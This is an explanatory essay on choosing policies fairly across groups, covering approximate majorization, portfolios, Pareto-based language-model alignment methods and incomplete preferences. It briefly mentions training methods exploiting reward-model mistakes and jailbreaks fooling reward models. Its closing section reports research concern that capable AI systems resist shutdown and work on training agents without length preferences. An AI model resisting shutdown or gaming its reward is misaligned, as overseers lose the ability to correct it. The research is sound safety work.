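A designer may not need the best policy under every welfare function if one policy is nearly best under all of them. Goel and Meyerson (2004), in *Simultaneous Optimization via Approximate Majorization for Concave Profits or Convex Costs*, work out when such a policy exists. They assume nonnegative returns and consider every welfare function U that is concave, never falls when somebody's return rises, does not depend on who gets which return, and is zero when everyone has zero. This class includes the generalized Gini functions, which range from the total to the minimum.

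A policy is *c-fair* if each of its running totals is at least 1/c of the highest value that any policy achieves for that total. Comparing running totals to within a factor of c in this way is called *approximate majorization*. Goel and Meyerson prove that a policy is c-fair exactly when it achieves at least 1/c of the best possible welfare under every function in the class.

One direction holds because each running total is a function in the class, so a policy that comes within a factor c for all the functions must do so for the running totals. For the other direction, let x be the returns of a c-fair policy and y those of any other. Multiplying x by c gives running totals at least as high as y's, so U(cx) ≥ U(y) for every function U in the class, by the link between Lorenz dominance and concave functions. Since U is concave and starts at zero, multiplying all returns by c raises welfare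 by at most a factor of c, so c × U(x) ≥ U(cx) ≥ U(y).

In the five-policy example, the highest running totals are 6, 12 and 22. A has 6, 12 and 18, so it falls short only in the overall total, where it reaches 18/22, or 82%. A therefore provides at least 82% of the best available welfare under every function in the class. E guarantees 67%, because its minimum is 4 and the best available is 6, and B guarantees only 50%. A planner willing to lose up to 18% of the achievable welfare can choose A without deciding how much priority the worst-off should have.

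A perfect solution, with c = 1, often doesn't exist. Goel and Meyerson give the example of dividing 6 units among three people when twice the first person's share plus the second's can be at most 3. The worst-off person can get at most 1, from (1, 1, 4), and the two worst-off together can get at most 3, from (0, 3, 3). No division achieves both, but (0.75, 1.5, 3.75) reaches 75% of each, and a little algebra shows that no division can reach a higher percentage of both.

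Goel and Meyerson prove that if the set of possible returns is convex, as it is when a program may randomise, some solution has a factor c that grows only logarithmically with natural features of the problem. A simple construction explains the logarithm. We go through the highest achievable running totals in order, taking a policy that achieves the first and another each time the value has doubled. We then choose among these m policies at random with equal probability. For every running total, one of them reaches at least half of the maximum, and the mixture keeps at least 1/m of what each one provides, so it is 2m-fair. Here m is one more than the number of doublings between the highest minimum and the highest total.

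This guarantee can be weak. If the highest total is 1,000 times the highest minimum, m is 10 and the mixture is guaranteed to provide only a twentieth of the best welfare. The actual factor for a given problem may be much better, and Goel and Meyerson find it when linear constraints describe the possible returns. They first solve a linear program for each running total to find its highest value, then solve one more to find the policy that comes closest to all of these values. The same method should work for planning in a known environment, where Perny and colleagues already use linear programs.

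Sometimes a large factor is unavoidable. *Fair Multi-Agent Persuasion with Submodular Constraints*, by Bai, Munagala and colleagues, studies an intermediary who knows the quality of funding proposals and decides how much to reveal to a panel, which then funds the proposals that look best. If the intermediary reveals everything, tiny differences in quality can decide who gets funded, but revealing too little hides large differences. When quality ranges from 1 to V, the paper gives a policy whose factor grows with log V. Earlier work had shown that the factor must grow at least as fast as log log V even when the panel picks a single winner, so no constant factor is possible.

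They also point to cases where one solution is exactly best for every function in the class. This happens when the only constraints are limits on what each subset of recipients can receive together, and those limits show diminishing returns. Budget caps on institutions and research areas can have this form. *A Characterization of Simultaneous Optimization, Majorization, and (Bi-)Submodular Polyhedra* (Schoot Uiterkamp, 2025) studies when such solutions exist. A constraint like the one in Goel and Meyerson's example, where a unit for one person uses twice as much as a unit for another, breaks this structure. The health programme could easily face such a constraint if some beneficiaries take longer to reach than others.

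An algorithm can divide network capacity among many users and come within a logarithmic factor of the optimum without knowing which welfare function applies (Cho and Goel, *Pricing for Fairness*, 2005). It works by adjusting prices and needs no central planner.

### A short list of policies

When no single policy is good enough, a designer can prepare several and let the people responsible choose. Kim and colleagues call this a *portfolio*. Their welfare functions are the power means

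M(v, p) = ((v₁^p + … + vₙ^p) / n)^(1/p),

where p can be any number up to 1. The average is at p = 1, the geometric mean at p = 0, and the minimum is the limit as p goes to minus infinity. An α-approximate portfolio contains, for every p, a policy that achieves at least a share α of the best possible power mean.

In the five-policy example, A alone is a portfolio with α = 0.82. Its share of the best score is lowest at p = 1, where A scores 6 and B scores 7.33. Adding B raises α to about 0.97. The portfolio's share is then lowest near p = −0.3, where A and B both score about 6.0 and E scores 6.2.

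The algorithm works up from low values of p:

1. Start at p = −ln n / ln(1/α). At this value and below, every policy's power mean is within a factor α of its minimum, so the best policy here is good enough for all lower values.
2. Search for a higher value of p up to which the current policy is still sure to achieve a share α of the best.
3. Find the best policy at that value, add it to the portfolio, and repeat until p reaches 1.

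The search works because a power mean never falls as p rises. Suppose a policy's score at p = a is at least α times the best possible score at a higher value, p = b. At any p between a and b, the policy scores at least as much as it does at a, and the best possible score is no higher than it is at b. The policy therefore scores at least α times the best possible score throughout the interval, so checking the two ends is enough.

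The number of policies is at most of the order of

ln κ / ln(1/α),

where κ is the largest possible reward for a single step divided by the smallest. The reason is that each new policy is needed only after the best possible score has risen by a certain factor, and it can't rise by more than κ in total. For κ = 100 and α = 0.9 the formula gives about 44. The number of groups doesn't appear in it, whereas a Pareto front can grow exponentially with the number of groups. But the bound requires every reward to be above zero. If a group can receive nothing at some step, κ is infinite and the bound no longer says anything.

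Kim and colleagues tested the algorithm on three problems. One uses data from ARMMAN, an Indian organisation that sends health messages to mothers by phone and can make only a limited number of live follow-up calls. The other two simulate disaster relief for 12 clusters of neighbourhoods and a taxi serving four routes. For each portfolio, the table shows the lowest share of the best power mean it achieved across the values of p they checked.

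| Policies in the portfolio | Health calls | Disaster relief | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.924 | 0.706 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.904 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.994 | 1.000 | – |
| 7 | 1.000 | – | – |
| 8 | – | – | 0.87 |
| 10 | – | – | 0.99 |

One policy was nearly enough for the health calls, and ten or fewer policies came close to 1 in every problem. Choosing policies at random did much worse. Seven random policies for the health calls averaged only 0.667.

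The taxi results go down as well as up, which Kim and colleagues attribute to randomness in training and the difficulty of finding optimal policies. The taxi problem also used a stricter measure, which calculates welfare for each run and then averages it, while the other two problems calculate welfare from average returns. A taxi that serves only one randomly chosen route per run looks fair when welfare is calculated from average returns, but unfair when it is calculated for each run.

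"Best" here means best among a fixed set of policies that Kim and colleagues had already trained. If all of these policies neglect some group, a portfolio can score 1.000 and still neglect that group. The fixed set also reduced the computation needed. The seven-policy portfolio for the health calls required 69 searches for a best policy. Without a ready-made set, each search would be a training run, although a policy trained for one value of p is a useful starting point for nearby values. A simpler method, which repeatedly splits the interval of p where the current policies seem weakest, reached 0.990 with seven searches. Its single policies also scored higher than the main algorithm's, at 0.938 for the health calls and 0.885 for disaster relief. The main algorithm is built only to reach the α that the designer requests, so it doesn't search for the best portfolio of a given size.

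Power means are also only one family of welfare functions, and they all treat the groups alike. They can represent disagreement about how much priority the worst-off should have, but not about which group matters more. In the five-policy example, A and B together achieve 97% for every power mean. But if all the weight goes to group 2, the better of A and B returns only 7, which is 58% of the 12 that C returns.

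## Has this been tried on language models?

Developers have tried Pareto methods on language models, but these methods nearly always compare qualities of a text, such as helpfulness or brevity, rather than the welfare of different people. Most also keep weights in some form, by recalculating them during training, deriving them from thresholds, or letting users state them in the prompt.

### Several judges and a rule for combining them

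To train a language model on several objectives, developers need a score for each one. Some scores come from simple calculations, such as a word count. Others come from *reward models*, separate neural networks trained on people's choices to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. The language model answers many prompts, and each answer gets a score for each objective. A rule then turns these scores into a single number that determines how much training raises or lowers the probability of that answer.

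Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, compared seven such rules, including a weighted sum, the lowest score, the median and the product. GPT-3.5-Turbo judged pairs of answers on about a dozen principles, such as factuality and empathy, and Williams trained one reward model per principle. In tests on a small language model, every rule did better than a single overall reward model, but the differences between the rules were indistinguishable from noise. The rule for combining the principles matters little when they mostly favor the same answer.

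The weights for the sum came from fitting the scores to human choices. The principle about sycophancy got a negative weight because people tended to choose the more flattering answers. Learning weights from data can therefore build in a preference that developers would reject if they saw it.

An earlier method, rewarded soups (2023), trains one copy of the model per objective and takes a weighted average of the copies' parameters. This offers many trade-offs after only a few training runs, but the user still has to choose the weights.

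### Learning only from answers that do well on everything

*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) presents PAMA, a method related to multiple-gradient descent that needs less compute. Multiple-gradient descent needs a full gradient for every objective, which takes a lot of compute when a model has billions of parameters. PAMA instead works with advantages, which measure how much better an answer did than expected. It replaces negative advantages with zero, then chooses the mixture of advantages closest to zero.

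Since none of the advantages is now negative, the result is the smallest one. Advantages of 0.8 and 0.3 give 0.3, while 0.8 and −0.3 give zero. If the program applies this to each answer separately, only answers that do better than expected on every objective contribute to the gradient. Nobody sets the weights, but the method still puts all the weight on the objective with the smallest advantage. Changing the units of one reward can change which objective that is.

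This rule can also miss improvements. Suppose a model gives three answers equally often, with these advantages on two objectives:

- P: (5, −1)
- Q: (−1, 5)
- R: (−4, −4)

A model that stopped giving R and split its answers between P and Q would gain 2 points on both objectives. The equally weighted sum of each answer's two advantages is 4 for P, 4 for Q and −8 for R, so training on it would push the model in that direction.

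PAMA's rule gives zero for every answer, so the model learns nothing. He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto-stationary point, but their derivation leaves out the averaging over answers that this example depends on.

PAMA has been tested on models with 125 million, 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each main test paired the objective of writing longer answers with one other, either positive sentiment, humour or harmlessness. PAMA did better overall than both a fixed weighted sum and an approximate form of multiple-gradient descent, which was often unstable.

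PAMA did much worse in a later comparison by Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*. They rebuilt PAMA from its description because the code was not public, and trained a model to solve mathematics problems correctly, briefly and clearly. With GRPO, a common algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt, PAMA reached 36% accuracy, against about 83% for fixed weights. The rebuilt version may differ from the original, but a rule that ignores every answer with mixed scores could easily leave the model too little to learn from.

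Comparing answers in pairs recovers some of the lost signal. P and Q both Pareto dominate R, although each is better than average in some respects and worse in others. Xu and colleagues use such pairs to learn from mixed answers that an earlier filter discards. Between 23% and 27% of the discarded answers contained exactly the right tool calls. Whether the filter discarded an answer also depended on which other answers the model produced. When the group grew from 4 answers to 64, the outcome changed for 16% of answers with two rewards and 27% with three.

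Their extra loss raises the probability of a dominating answer relative to the one it dominates. With their settings, the push from one pair starts at about 0.005, while a typical advantage in the main objective is around 1. The equally weighted objective therefore probably has the most influence on training. Adding the pairs still gave better results than three rival methods on models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

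*POCA* (2026), which trains a model to generate images containing text, gives dominance a larger role. Within each group, images that no other image dominates provide a positive signal, images that dominate no other provide a negative one, and the rest provide none. An image that is incomparable with all the others meets both conditions, and with many objectives, most images would do so.

### Weights that change during training

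Lu and colleagues propose two methods. The first keeps the relative weights of accuracy, brevity and clarity fixed at values set by people, and multiplies the whole reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2. The factor is larger when the latest version of the model has increased the hypervolume of the front.

This factor should have no effect in the usual form of GRPO, because the algorithm divides by the spread of rewards within each group, which cancels any common factor. The method's average results Pareto dominated those of fixed weights in four of nine comparisons, which covered three training algorithms and three sets of weights. In the other five, neither dominated the other.

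The second method starts with equal weights and changes them at every step. It takes the dot product of each objective's gradient with the sum of all the gradients, and raises the weight of objectives with a large dot product. In the earlier example of two gradients at right angles with lengths of 3 and 1, the dot products are 9 and 1, so weight moves towards the longer gradient. Multiple-gradient descent, by contrast, gives the longer gradient a weight of 0.1.

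This version did better. With GRPO, it matched the accuracy of the best fixed weights (83.6%), scored higher on clarity, and used 650 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer instead of 831. The weight on brevity fell from a third to about a fifth because the model quickly learned to be brief. But on two other models, answers became less accurate as they got shorter, and Lu and colleagues report limited gains.

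The rule would be hard to defend if the objectives represented the interests of different groups. Suppose two of three groups want the same change and the third wants the opposite, with gradients of equal length. The dot products are then 1, 1 and −1, so the third group loses weight because it disagrees with the majority.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, keep the user's weights because, they argue, multiple-gradient descent can stop at an arbitrary Pareto-stationary point that does not reflect the trade-off the user wanted. Their method starts from the weighted gradient and adds a correction that helps the objectives that would otherwise improve least. It caps each objective's share of the correction at the user's weight for that objective, so the correction cannot favour an objective the user cares little about. They prove that training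 approaches stationary points of the weighted loss, which are also Pareto-stationary.

### Thresholds in place of weights

In *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025) doubt that users can say what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would mean. The designer instead chooses one primary objective, and their method, MOPO, maximises it while keeping the others above set thresholds.

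Weights come back in the solution. MOPO raises the probability of an answer according to

p + λ₁q₁ + λ₂q₂ + …,

where p is the chance that a judge prefers the answer on the primary objective and each q is the same chance for another objective. Each λ is a multiplier that grows when its objective falls below the threshold and shrinks when the objective is safely above it. The multipliers are weights relative to the primary objective, and the thresholds determine them.

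In practice, MOPO regularly resets each threshold to a fixed fraction of what a recent version of the model achieved. If that fraction is 0.9, an objective could in principle fall by 10% between resets, leaving it at about 35% of its starting level after ten resets. So the designer's choice of primary objective matters, even though nobody has stated how much more that objective should count.

Agnihotri and colleagues also tested a baseline that is close to training on Pareto dominance alone. It uses only pairs of answers on which all the judges agree. The table shows some of their results for a model with 7 billion parameters, on normalised scales.

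| Training method | Helpful | Humorous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 |
| Weighted combination (MODPO) | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.08 |
| Only pairs on which the judges agree | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| User-supplied weights (PARM) | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Training only on pairs where the objectives agreed beat one weighted method on all three objectives. But PARM and MOPO both did better still, so discarding the conflicting pairs hurt performance. Neither PARM nor MOPO dominates the other, because PARM is more harmless and MOPO does better on the other two objectives. In a simpler problem with a known Pareto front, training only on agreed pairs missed large parts of the front.

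### Practising the weightings a model serves worst

In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) let users write the weights into the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". When asked which animals people can hunt for fun, their model gives a list if all the weight is on helpfulness. With equal weights, it also advises checking local laws, and with all the weight on harmlessness, it refuses to answer.

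MAESTRO computes the gradient from an ordinary weighted sum of advantages, with the weights taken from the prompt. Its new part is a second algorithm that shifts the distribution of training weightings towards those under which the current model scores worst. Unlike the max-min methods described earlier, where a single policy must do well under every weighting at once, MAESTRO gives the model the weighting before it answers.

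Lee and colleagues show why training on a fixed distribution of weights is risky. Training mostly on near-equal weights was the best of three fixed choices for harmlessness and helpfulness, but the worst for humour and helpfulness. MAESTRO matched or beat all three on both pairs. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it also had the highest hypervolume on every pair of objectives they tested. MAESTRO took 9 GPU hours to train, compared with 19 for rewarded soups and 102 for eleven separate runs with different weights.

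### The same judges train and grade the models

Most of these experiments grade a model using the kind of score that trained it, so a method can do well by exploiting a reward model's mistakes. Lee and colleagues checked for this by regrading existing answers with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but scores fell sharply for a rival method that had trained well under the original reward models. Lu and colleagues avoid part of the problem because a program can check whether a mathematical answer is correct.

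The usual measures also favour some trade-offs over others. Besides hypervolume, Lee and colleagues use measures based on weighted sums, including a model's score under the weighting where it does worst. These measures favour methods trained on weighted sums and don't reward compromises that no weighted sum selects.

The main tests of the Pareto methods here used at most three objectives. Pareto dominance tends to rank fewer pairs with each added objective, so these tests are weak evidence about training for many groups. Some of the objectives also hardly conflicted. In Lee and colleagues' summarisation task, the two reward models' scores were almost independent, so there was little trade-off to learn.

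### Qualities of a text and the welfare of people

Pareto dominance makes sense for qualities of a text because it compares brevity only with brevity and safety only with safety. Lorenz dominance is unsuitable because it also favors more equal scores. Suppose one answer scores 0.2 for brevity and 0.9 for safety, and another scores 0.5 for brevity and 0.6 for safety. The totals are equal and the second answer's scores are closer together, so generalized Lorenz dominance ranks it higher despite the loss of safety. Equalizing scores can make sense when they represent different people, as a matter of fairness, but there is no moral reason to make brevity equal to safety.

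These objectives are far from anyone's welfare, as their treatment of length shows. Lu and colleagues reward shorter answers, He and Maghsudi reward longer ones, and Xu and colleagues reward longer reasoning up to 512 words.

This probably explains why research on language models uses Pareto dominance and hardly ever Lorenz dominance. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) does draw Lorenz curves, but it uses them to measure how evenly a trained model's success is spread over test problems. That measure is informative about reliability but not about justice, since test problems have no claim to be solved.

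Some work treats the entries as people. MaxMin-RLHF, a method from 2024, learns separate reward models for different groups of annotators and trains for the group with the lowest reward. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) proposes reward models that incorporate egalitarian welfare or Nash welfare, which is the product of the groups' returns. Both choose a single welfare function, so they rank every pair of outcomes. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) tests 20 language models on allocating tasks among simulated recipients. Most favoured productivity and produced severe inequality, but the study only evaluates existing models and does not train them.

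Scoring groups of people instead of qualities would not be enough to make Lorenz dominance usable, because the groups' scores would also need a common scale. A reward model trained on choices between two answers learns only the difference between their rewards. Adding 5 to all of one group's rewards would leave the predicted choices unchanged, but it could change which group looks worst off. The sizes of the differences aren't comparable between groups either, because a group that chooses more consistently gets larger differences even if it cares no more about the outcome.

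Developers could instead measure how often each group prefers the new model's answers to the old model's. That puts every group on a scale from 0 to 1, but it counts a mild preference as much as a strong one.

### Annotators whose group is unknown

Training data often does not record which group an annotator belongs to. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, treat every recorded choice as a separate objective. A candidate reward function passes if it ranks that pair of answers as the annotator did. Their method, POPL, then works as follows:

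1. Put the choices in random order.
2. Keep the candidates that pass the first choice, then those among them that pass the second, and so on. Skip any choice that all the remaining candidates fail.
3. Save a surviving candidate and repeat with a new order until there is a full set.
4. Make small random changes to the set and start again.

When two groups' choices conflict, the earlier choice takes precedence, so different orders preserve different groups' views. The method uses no explicit weights or gradient, but a group that supplies 90% of the choices comes first about 90% of the time, so its size affects how many of the saved candidates represent it.

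The language-model test used choices that annotators had made for either helpfulness or harmlessness, without labels showing which, so the hidden groups were again qualities of a text. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers, fooled a standard reward model 25.1% of the time and POPL's average over its candidates 17.6% of the time, but accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.1%. A rival method that predicts a range of rewards for each answer and uses a low value from that range did better than POPL on both measures, at 13.4% and 66.2%. The test covered only reward models and did not train a language model to write answers.

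*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that without information about the annotators, such as group labels, no method can reliably learn even which of two answers has the higher average reward across user types.

Suppose 70% of annotators value answer X one point above answer Y, and the other 30% value Y three points above X. Under the Bradley–Terry model, about 53% of choices favour X, although Y's average reward is 0.2 points higher. If everyone valued X just 0.1 points above Y, X would still get about 53% of choices, and it would have the higher average reward. A Lorenz comparison needs each group's welfare separately, so developers who want to use one have to record who made each choice.

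## Do the weights come back when one policy has to act?

Developers who know each group's returns can compare policies by dominance, but they still have to deploy one. The most serious objection to the approach is that this choice brings the weights back. If the program may randomise, every policy on the Pareto front maximises some weighted sum of the groups' returns.

### The supporting-weights theorem

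Suppose a program can pick one of several policies at random at the start and then follow it throughout. Its expected returns are an average of those policies' returns, so every point on the straight line between two achievable return vectors is also achievable, which means the set of achievable return vectors is convex. *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (2025) proves that this holds even when the program can observe only part of its situation.

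When the set of achievable return vectors is convex, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum with non-negative weights. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) states this for software that serves two people, but it holds for any number of groups. If v is the return vector of a Pareto-optimal policy, the vectors that are better than v for every group form a second convex set. The two sets don't overlap, so a flat surface can separate them. The slope of that surface gives each group a weight, and under these weights no achievable vector scores higher than v. No weight can be negative, because raising that group's return far enough would then put a vector that is better for every group on the wrong side of the surface.

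A weight of zero would mean ignoring a group. In 1953, Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell studied when all the weights can be positive. This is possible if the set has flat sides and finitely many corners, as it usually does in problems with finitely many states and actions. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves this for reinforcement learning, and *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves a similar result for long-run average costs.

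*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) concludes that a learner needs the full Pareto front only if it is not allowed to randomise and the users' welfare function is not linear, a result the survey calls surprising. Otherwise, the convex coverage set is enough, with lotteries between its policies where necessary.

### Which of the five policies have weights behind them

In the five-policy example, A returns (6, 6, 6), B (12, 7, 3), C (3, 12, 5), D (5, 6, 6) and E (9, 4, 7). Suppose the program is not allowed to randomise. If every set of weights on the three groups is equally likely, B is best for 40.7% of them, C for 36.5% and E for 22.8%. A is on the Pareto front but is never best, because it scores 6 under any weights that add up to 1 and the best available score is always at least 6.4. So a planner who chooses A is not acting on any weighting of the groups, and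 the objection fails in this case.

If lotteries are allowed, A is no longer on the front, because the earlier mixture of 30% C and 70% E returns (7.2, 6.4, 6.4). Many weightings support this lottery, with weights from 0 to about 0.27 on group 1 and from about 0.43 to 0.8 on group 3.

A planner could still prefer A for a decision made only once, because no single run of the lottery returns (7.2, 6.4, 6.4). Each run leaves some group with 3 or 4, whereas A gives everyone 6. The theorem applies to expected returns, and a planner who cares about equality in the actual result may reject that measure.

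That defence is weaker for repeated decisions. Suppose the returns are annual and the same people live with the policy for two years. Running A twice gives each group 12. Running C in one year and E in the other requires no lottery and gives (12, 16, 12), which is better for group 2 and the same for the others.

The same reasoning applies to a long series of decisions. If the series maximises a weighted sum, each decision must maximise that same sum, because otherwise changing one decision would raise the total. The set of achievable averages also gets closer to convex as the number of decisions grows. An organisation that makes many decisions for the same groups, and wants totals that can't be improved for everyone, will therefore act almost as if it had one fixed weighting.

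The weights can also shift over time if people disagree about facts. *Servant of Many Masters* lets each person calculate expected returns from their own beliefs. Suppose two people start with equal weights, and one gives a rise in demand a probability of 0.8 while the other gives it 0.2. The weighted sum multiplies each person's returns after a rise by the probability they gave it, so if demand does rise, the program will give the first person four times the weight of the second from then on.

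### Inferred weights and endorsed weights

Defenders of incomplete orderings can reply that weights inferred from a choice may not be weights anyone held. Suppose a planner treats all the groups alike but thinks that nobody needs a return above 9. The planner counts returns only up to 9, which gives totals of 20 for E, 19 for B, 18 for A, and 17 each for C and D, and so chooses E. An observer who assumed a weighted sum of named groups would wrongly conclude that group 3 had at least 3/7 of the weight. One who assumed rank weights would wrongly explain the choice as a tie, since no rank weights put E alone in first place.

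*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a formal study of how agents can act on incomplete preferences, gives the example of a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, we can predict that it will end up there. But we can't conclude that it preferred the hay, because going to the water was equally permissible.

*There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on whether capable AI systems must have complete preferences, uses the small-improvement test described earlier to distinguish incomparable options from equally good ones. Developers could apply the test to a trained system by slightly raising one policy's returns and checking whether the system switches.

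The reply correctly describes what the designers believe, but it doesn't help the people affected. Group 3 gets 3 under B instead of the 7 it would get under E, whether the designers endorsed a low weight for it or picked B at random. Group 3 can reasonably ask why, and the fact that neither policy ranked higher explains only why B was allowed. The designers still have to defend the rule that picked B from the undominated policies.

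### Where weights enter unnoticed

Often nobody states such a rule, and technical settings make the choice instead. The table gives three examples with the same five policies.

| Setting | One value | Result | Another value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units, when adding up returns equally | Original returns | B is best | Each group's returns rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | E is best |
| Reference point, when comparing the volume each policy dominates | (0, 0, 0) | B and E tie for largest | (3, 3, 3) | A is largest; B and C have no volume |
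| Weightings sampled in training | All equally likely | B 40.7%, C 36.5%, E 22.8% | Only those giving each group at least 0.3 | Always B |

Rescaling returns, as Lorenz Conditioned Networks routinely do, can reverse generalized Lorenz dominance, although it doesn't affect Pareto dominance. In this example, group 1's returns range from 3 to 12 and group 3's from 3 to 7. Rescaling both to run from 0 to 1 makes a point for group 3 count 2.25 times as much as a point for group 1. B ranks above C on the original scale. After rescaling, B's running totals are (0, 0.375, 1.375) and C's are (0, 0.5, 1.5), so C ranks above B.

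Recommender systems have a similar problem. Do and Usunier note that several earlier systems divide the exposure each item receives by its average value to users. Perfect equality on that scale gives an item worth 0.8 to the average user four times the exposure of one worth 0.2. That may be a sensible idea of merit, but choosing that scale is a moral judgement.

Uniform sampling of weightings is also common. Michailidis and colleagues describe an earlier method, PD-MORL, that samples evenly across the whole range. Even sampling isn't neutral between policies, because the share of training each one receives depends on the shape of the front.

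Pareto and Lorenz Conditioned Networks penalize crowding to keep their stored runs varied, which can work against compromises. Of the four policies on the Pareto front, A and E are the closest pair, so the penalty falls on them before B and C, which each give one group 12. Gradient methods that raise every return at once introduce weights in another way, because where they stop depends on the starting policy and the units.

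Before deployment, developers could publish the range of weightings under which their chosen policy is best. A linear program can find this range for any policy on the front, and multiple-gradient descent already calculates its own weights at every step. If no weighting makes the policy best, as with A, the developers could say so and explain why they chose it.

### Choosing without a best option

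Choosing among unranked options can be rational. In *Reason and Justice*, Sen (2016) distinguishes an *optimal* option, which is at least as good as every alternative, from a *maximal* one, which no alternative is better than. Under generalized Lorenz dominance, A, B and E are all maximal and none is optimal. Sen argues that reasoning can legitimately end with a maximal option, and that insisting on an optimal one needlessly limits what reasoning about ethics can achieve.

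Sen's main example is a man who can stop terrorists from destroying the ancient city of Nineveh, which would kill no one, or from killing a thousand people elsewhere, but not both. Even after careful thought, he may be unable to rank the two losses. He can still be sure that either is better than the destruction of all of Iraq, and he has good reason to choose one of the two and reject the worse alternatives.

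The simplest way to pick a policy is to let people choose from the front after training, as Michailidis and colleagues propose. But if those people represent the groups, they may disagree. If each of the three groups votes for whichever policy gives it more, B beats A by two votes to one, A beats C, and C beats B. Whoever sets the order of the votes can then decide the winner.

Some systems let the user state a preference at the time of use. Lorenz Conditioned Networks take a desired return vector as input, and other networks take weights. This works well if the results affect only that user, but in a public programme, one person's stated preference determines what everyone gets. The request can also be impossible to meet. If an official asks for 12 for every group and no policy can achieve it, the network produces a compromise that nobody specified.

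Drawing lots still requires a judgement about each option's odds. In an even lottery over A, B, C and E, adding a near-copy of B raises the chance of getting something like B from 25% to 40%. The original lottery also wastes welfare, because replacing A's share with the mixture of C and E raises the average result from (7.5, 7.25, 5.25) to (7.8, 7.35, 5.35).

A more cautious rule keeps the current policy unless another one ranks above it. This avoids some mistakes, but it effectively gives a veto to any group doing well under the current policy. It can also block improvements that take more than one step. Suppose the current policy is D and the only way to reach A is to adopt B first. B and D are unranked, so the rule doesn't allow the first step, even though A is better than D for group 1 and no worse for the others.

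The last option is to wait. Whether that makes sense depends on why the options are unranked. Sen calls incompleteness *tentative* if more information or thought might resolve it, and *assertive* if the reasoning is complete and the gap remains. Waiting helps only in the tentative case, and even then it can be worse than choosing either option. In the old story, Buridan's ass starved because it could not decide which of two haystacks was better.

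### From A to B to D

A rule that permits any move between unranked options can lead, over several moves, to an option that ranks below the first. Suppose a developer approves each software update as long as it does not rank below the version it replaces. The first version is A. An update to B passes because A and B are unranked, and an update from B to D passes for the same reason. But D, at (5, 6, 6), is worse for group 1 than A, at (6, 6, 6), and better for nobody.

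The loss can be much larger. If a policy returning (4, 4, 4) were available, generalized Lorenz dominance would not rank B above it, because B gives its worst-off group only 3. Two approved updates could therefore reduce every group's return by a third. Pareto dominance would even allow a move from B to (0, 0, 4), since group 3 gains a point.

Philosophers call this sequence a *money pump*, a series of trades that leaves someone worse off than if they had refused them all. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses it to argue that rational preferences must be complete. *There are no coherence theorems* disputes this, pointing out that the agent isn't forced into the bad outcome, because keeping B at the second step is just as permissible as moving to D.

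To fix this, the essay proposes that the agent never choose an option that ranks below one it has already turned down. After leaving A for B, the agent must refuse D, which ranks below A. This rule never forces an agent that plans ahead to act against its own ordering. If the only alternative to D were some X that ranked below D, X would also rank below A. Everything that could follow from leaving A would then be worse than A, so the agent would not have left.

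This argument assumes that the agent knows in advance which options it will face and can predict its own later choices. But real programmes change unexpectedly. If B loses its funding and only D remains, the agent has to break the rule. To follow the rule, the agent also has to remember every option it has turned down. The developer above would have to check each update against all rejected versions, using return estimates that may be years old.

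*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proposes a related rule for whole plans. At each step, the agent considers the plans still acceptable and discards any that ranked below another plan earlier. The paper proves that this avoids dominated plans, including in many problems that involve chance. It also examines a possible drawback, which it calls *trammelling*. An agent that has turned down A will refuse to move from B to D, while an agent that has never faced A may accept. The first agent behaves as though it preferred B to D, so its history has the same effect as a weighting. If this happened often enough, the agent might end up acting on a complete ranking.

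According to the paper, this cannot happen completely. The agent's ordering gains no rankings unless new options appear, and even then the number of mutually incomparable options limits how many it can gain. That is reassuring about the agent's preferences, but which options came up first can still affect which policy the groups concerned live under.

Another repair is *resolute choice*, in which the agent picks a plan at the start and keeps to it even if it would later choose differently. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) describes this as cooperation between a person's present and future selves, and raises the question of whether people are psychologically capable of it. Software can easily store and follow a plan. Resolute choice is harder for the people in charge, who would have to bind their successors to an early decision and give up the chance to switch policies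 when they dislike the results.

The simplest repair is to pick one admissible weighting and keep using it. If every group has a positive weight, A always scores higher than D, so the sequence cannot happen. This needs no memory or foresight, but it gives up on acting without exact weights.

### Training an agent to lack a preference

Some of the most direct experiments on incomplete preferences come from research on shutdown. Researchers worry that a capable AI system will resist being switched off because it can achieve more by running longer. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. A good short run then ranks above a bad short run, but neither ranks above or below a long run, which is the same pattern as A, D and B.

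During training, the agent repeats a task many times. The training method divides each score by the best possible score for a run of the same length, then reduces the reward the more often the agent has already chosen that length. The agent therefore gets the most reward by doing the task well and varying the length. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, found that this worked for simple agents on small grids.

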